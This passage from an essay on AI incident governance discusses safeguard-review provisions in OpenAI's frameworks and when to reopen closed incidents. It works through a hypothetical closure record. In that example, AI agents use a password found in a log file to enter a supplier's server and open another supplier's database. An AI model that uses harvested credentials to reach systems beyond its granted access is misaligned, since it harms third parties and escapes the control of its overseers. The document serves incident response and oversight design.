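OpenAI's frameworks contain parts of such a list. When OpenAI accepts the risks of a model, it records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for doing so might no longer hold. It also promises to update its published report on a model if, for example, further training changes the model's abilities or a serious incident undermines those reasons. At least every six months, it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need an update, but it may skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That exception is reasonable for a report that will soon be out of date, but it would be dangerous for a closed incident, because a more capable model is a reason to test the repair again.

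The Preparedness Framework has a similar provision for safeguards. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't commit OpenAI to restoring a restriction during that review. If a safeguard keeps attackers away from a dangerous ability, the restriction should return immediately and stay until the review ends. For a less important safeguard, it may be enough to reopen the investigation while customers keep their access.

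Evidence for reopening a case may come from another company. Amodei argued that every frontier developer should act as though the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Developers often use similar training methods and security software, so a fault at one may exist at several. A closure record could therefore name the shared software and require a new check if another developer reports a failure in it.

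Triggers that are too broad would reopen cases constantly. If every software update counted as a new model, staff would keep repeating old tests and might start approving updates without much thought. Doctors found more infections in patients taking natalizumab from 2008 onwards, but the drug stayed on the market because the regulator had expected some cases and judged that the benefits outweighed the risk. A developer that expects a few minor incidents should likewise state how many would reopen the case.

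The 737 MAX shows why a trigger for reopening a case should refer to a cause. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight. The fault had nothing to do with the software behind the earlier crashes, so the FAA treated it as a new problem. It grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel, and less than three weeks later it approved a procedure for inspecting them and returning them to service. Reopening the 2019 case would have grounded many unaffected aircraft.

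### A completed closure record

The hypothetical developer whose agent entered a supplier's server closed its incident on 20 June. In the version below, it must instead submit a closure record to its board's safety committee, which refuses to close the case that day.

The developer had searched the logs of only one of its forty customers. It argued that no other customer had complained, but a company may not know that an agent has entered its server. The committee gave the developer until 24 July to search the remaining logs. The developer found another case, from 29 April, in which an agent at a different customer had opened a second supplier's database. It told that supplier the next day, and the committee closed the incident at its second review.

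The committee didn't require a quiet period like the 60 days in the earlier example, because testers could reproduce the incident. In 31 of 200 test runs before the repair (15.5%), agents used a password from a log. In 400 runs after the repair, the developer's strongest model never obtained or used one, which gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the rate.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident | On 10 May an agent used a password from a log file to enter a supplier's server |
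| Decision-maker | The board's safety committee. Management can't overrule a refusal |
| First review, 20 June | Refused because the log search was incomplete |
| Second review, 24 July | Closed |
| Residual risk | Agents may find passwords somewhere other than the logs |
| Still in force | The capability alert, the limit of forty customers, and extra monitoring until 22 October unless the committee renews it |

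| Condition | Evidence | Checker | Result | Reopening trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activity has stopped | The developer cut off the agent and replaced the password on 10 May. The server's logs show no later entry | The supplier | Met on 20 June | Anyone tries to use the old password |
| Staff have searched past logs | On 20 June, the logs of one customer. By 8 July, the logs of all forty, in which the search found 19 of 20 planted cases | Outside evaluator | Not met on 20 June. Met on 24 July | Someone finds a case that the search missed |
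| Investigators know the cause | Agents used passwords in 31 of 200 test runs with the old logs, and in none of 200 after staff removed the passwords | Engineers from another team | Met on 20 June | An agent obtains a password from another source |
| The repair addresses the cause | A scan of all forty customers' systems found no passwords in the logs. Agents now receive passwords that expire after ten minutes | Outside evaluator | Met on 20 June | A monthly scan finds a password in a log |
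| The repair withstands the strongest model | No unauthorised entry in 400 attempts | Outside evaluator | Met on 20 June | A new model scores at least 10 points higher on the escape tests |
| Affected parties know what happened | Both suppliers confirmed that they had received dates, technical details and a list of the files opened | The board's lawyer | Met on 20 June for the first supplier and on 24 July for the second | The developer identifies another affected party |
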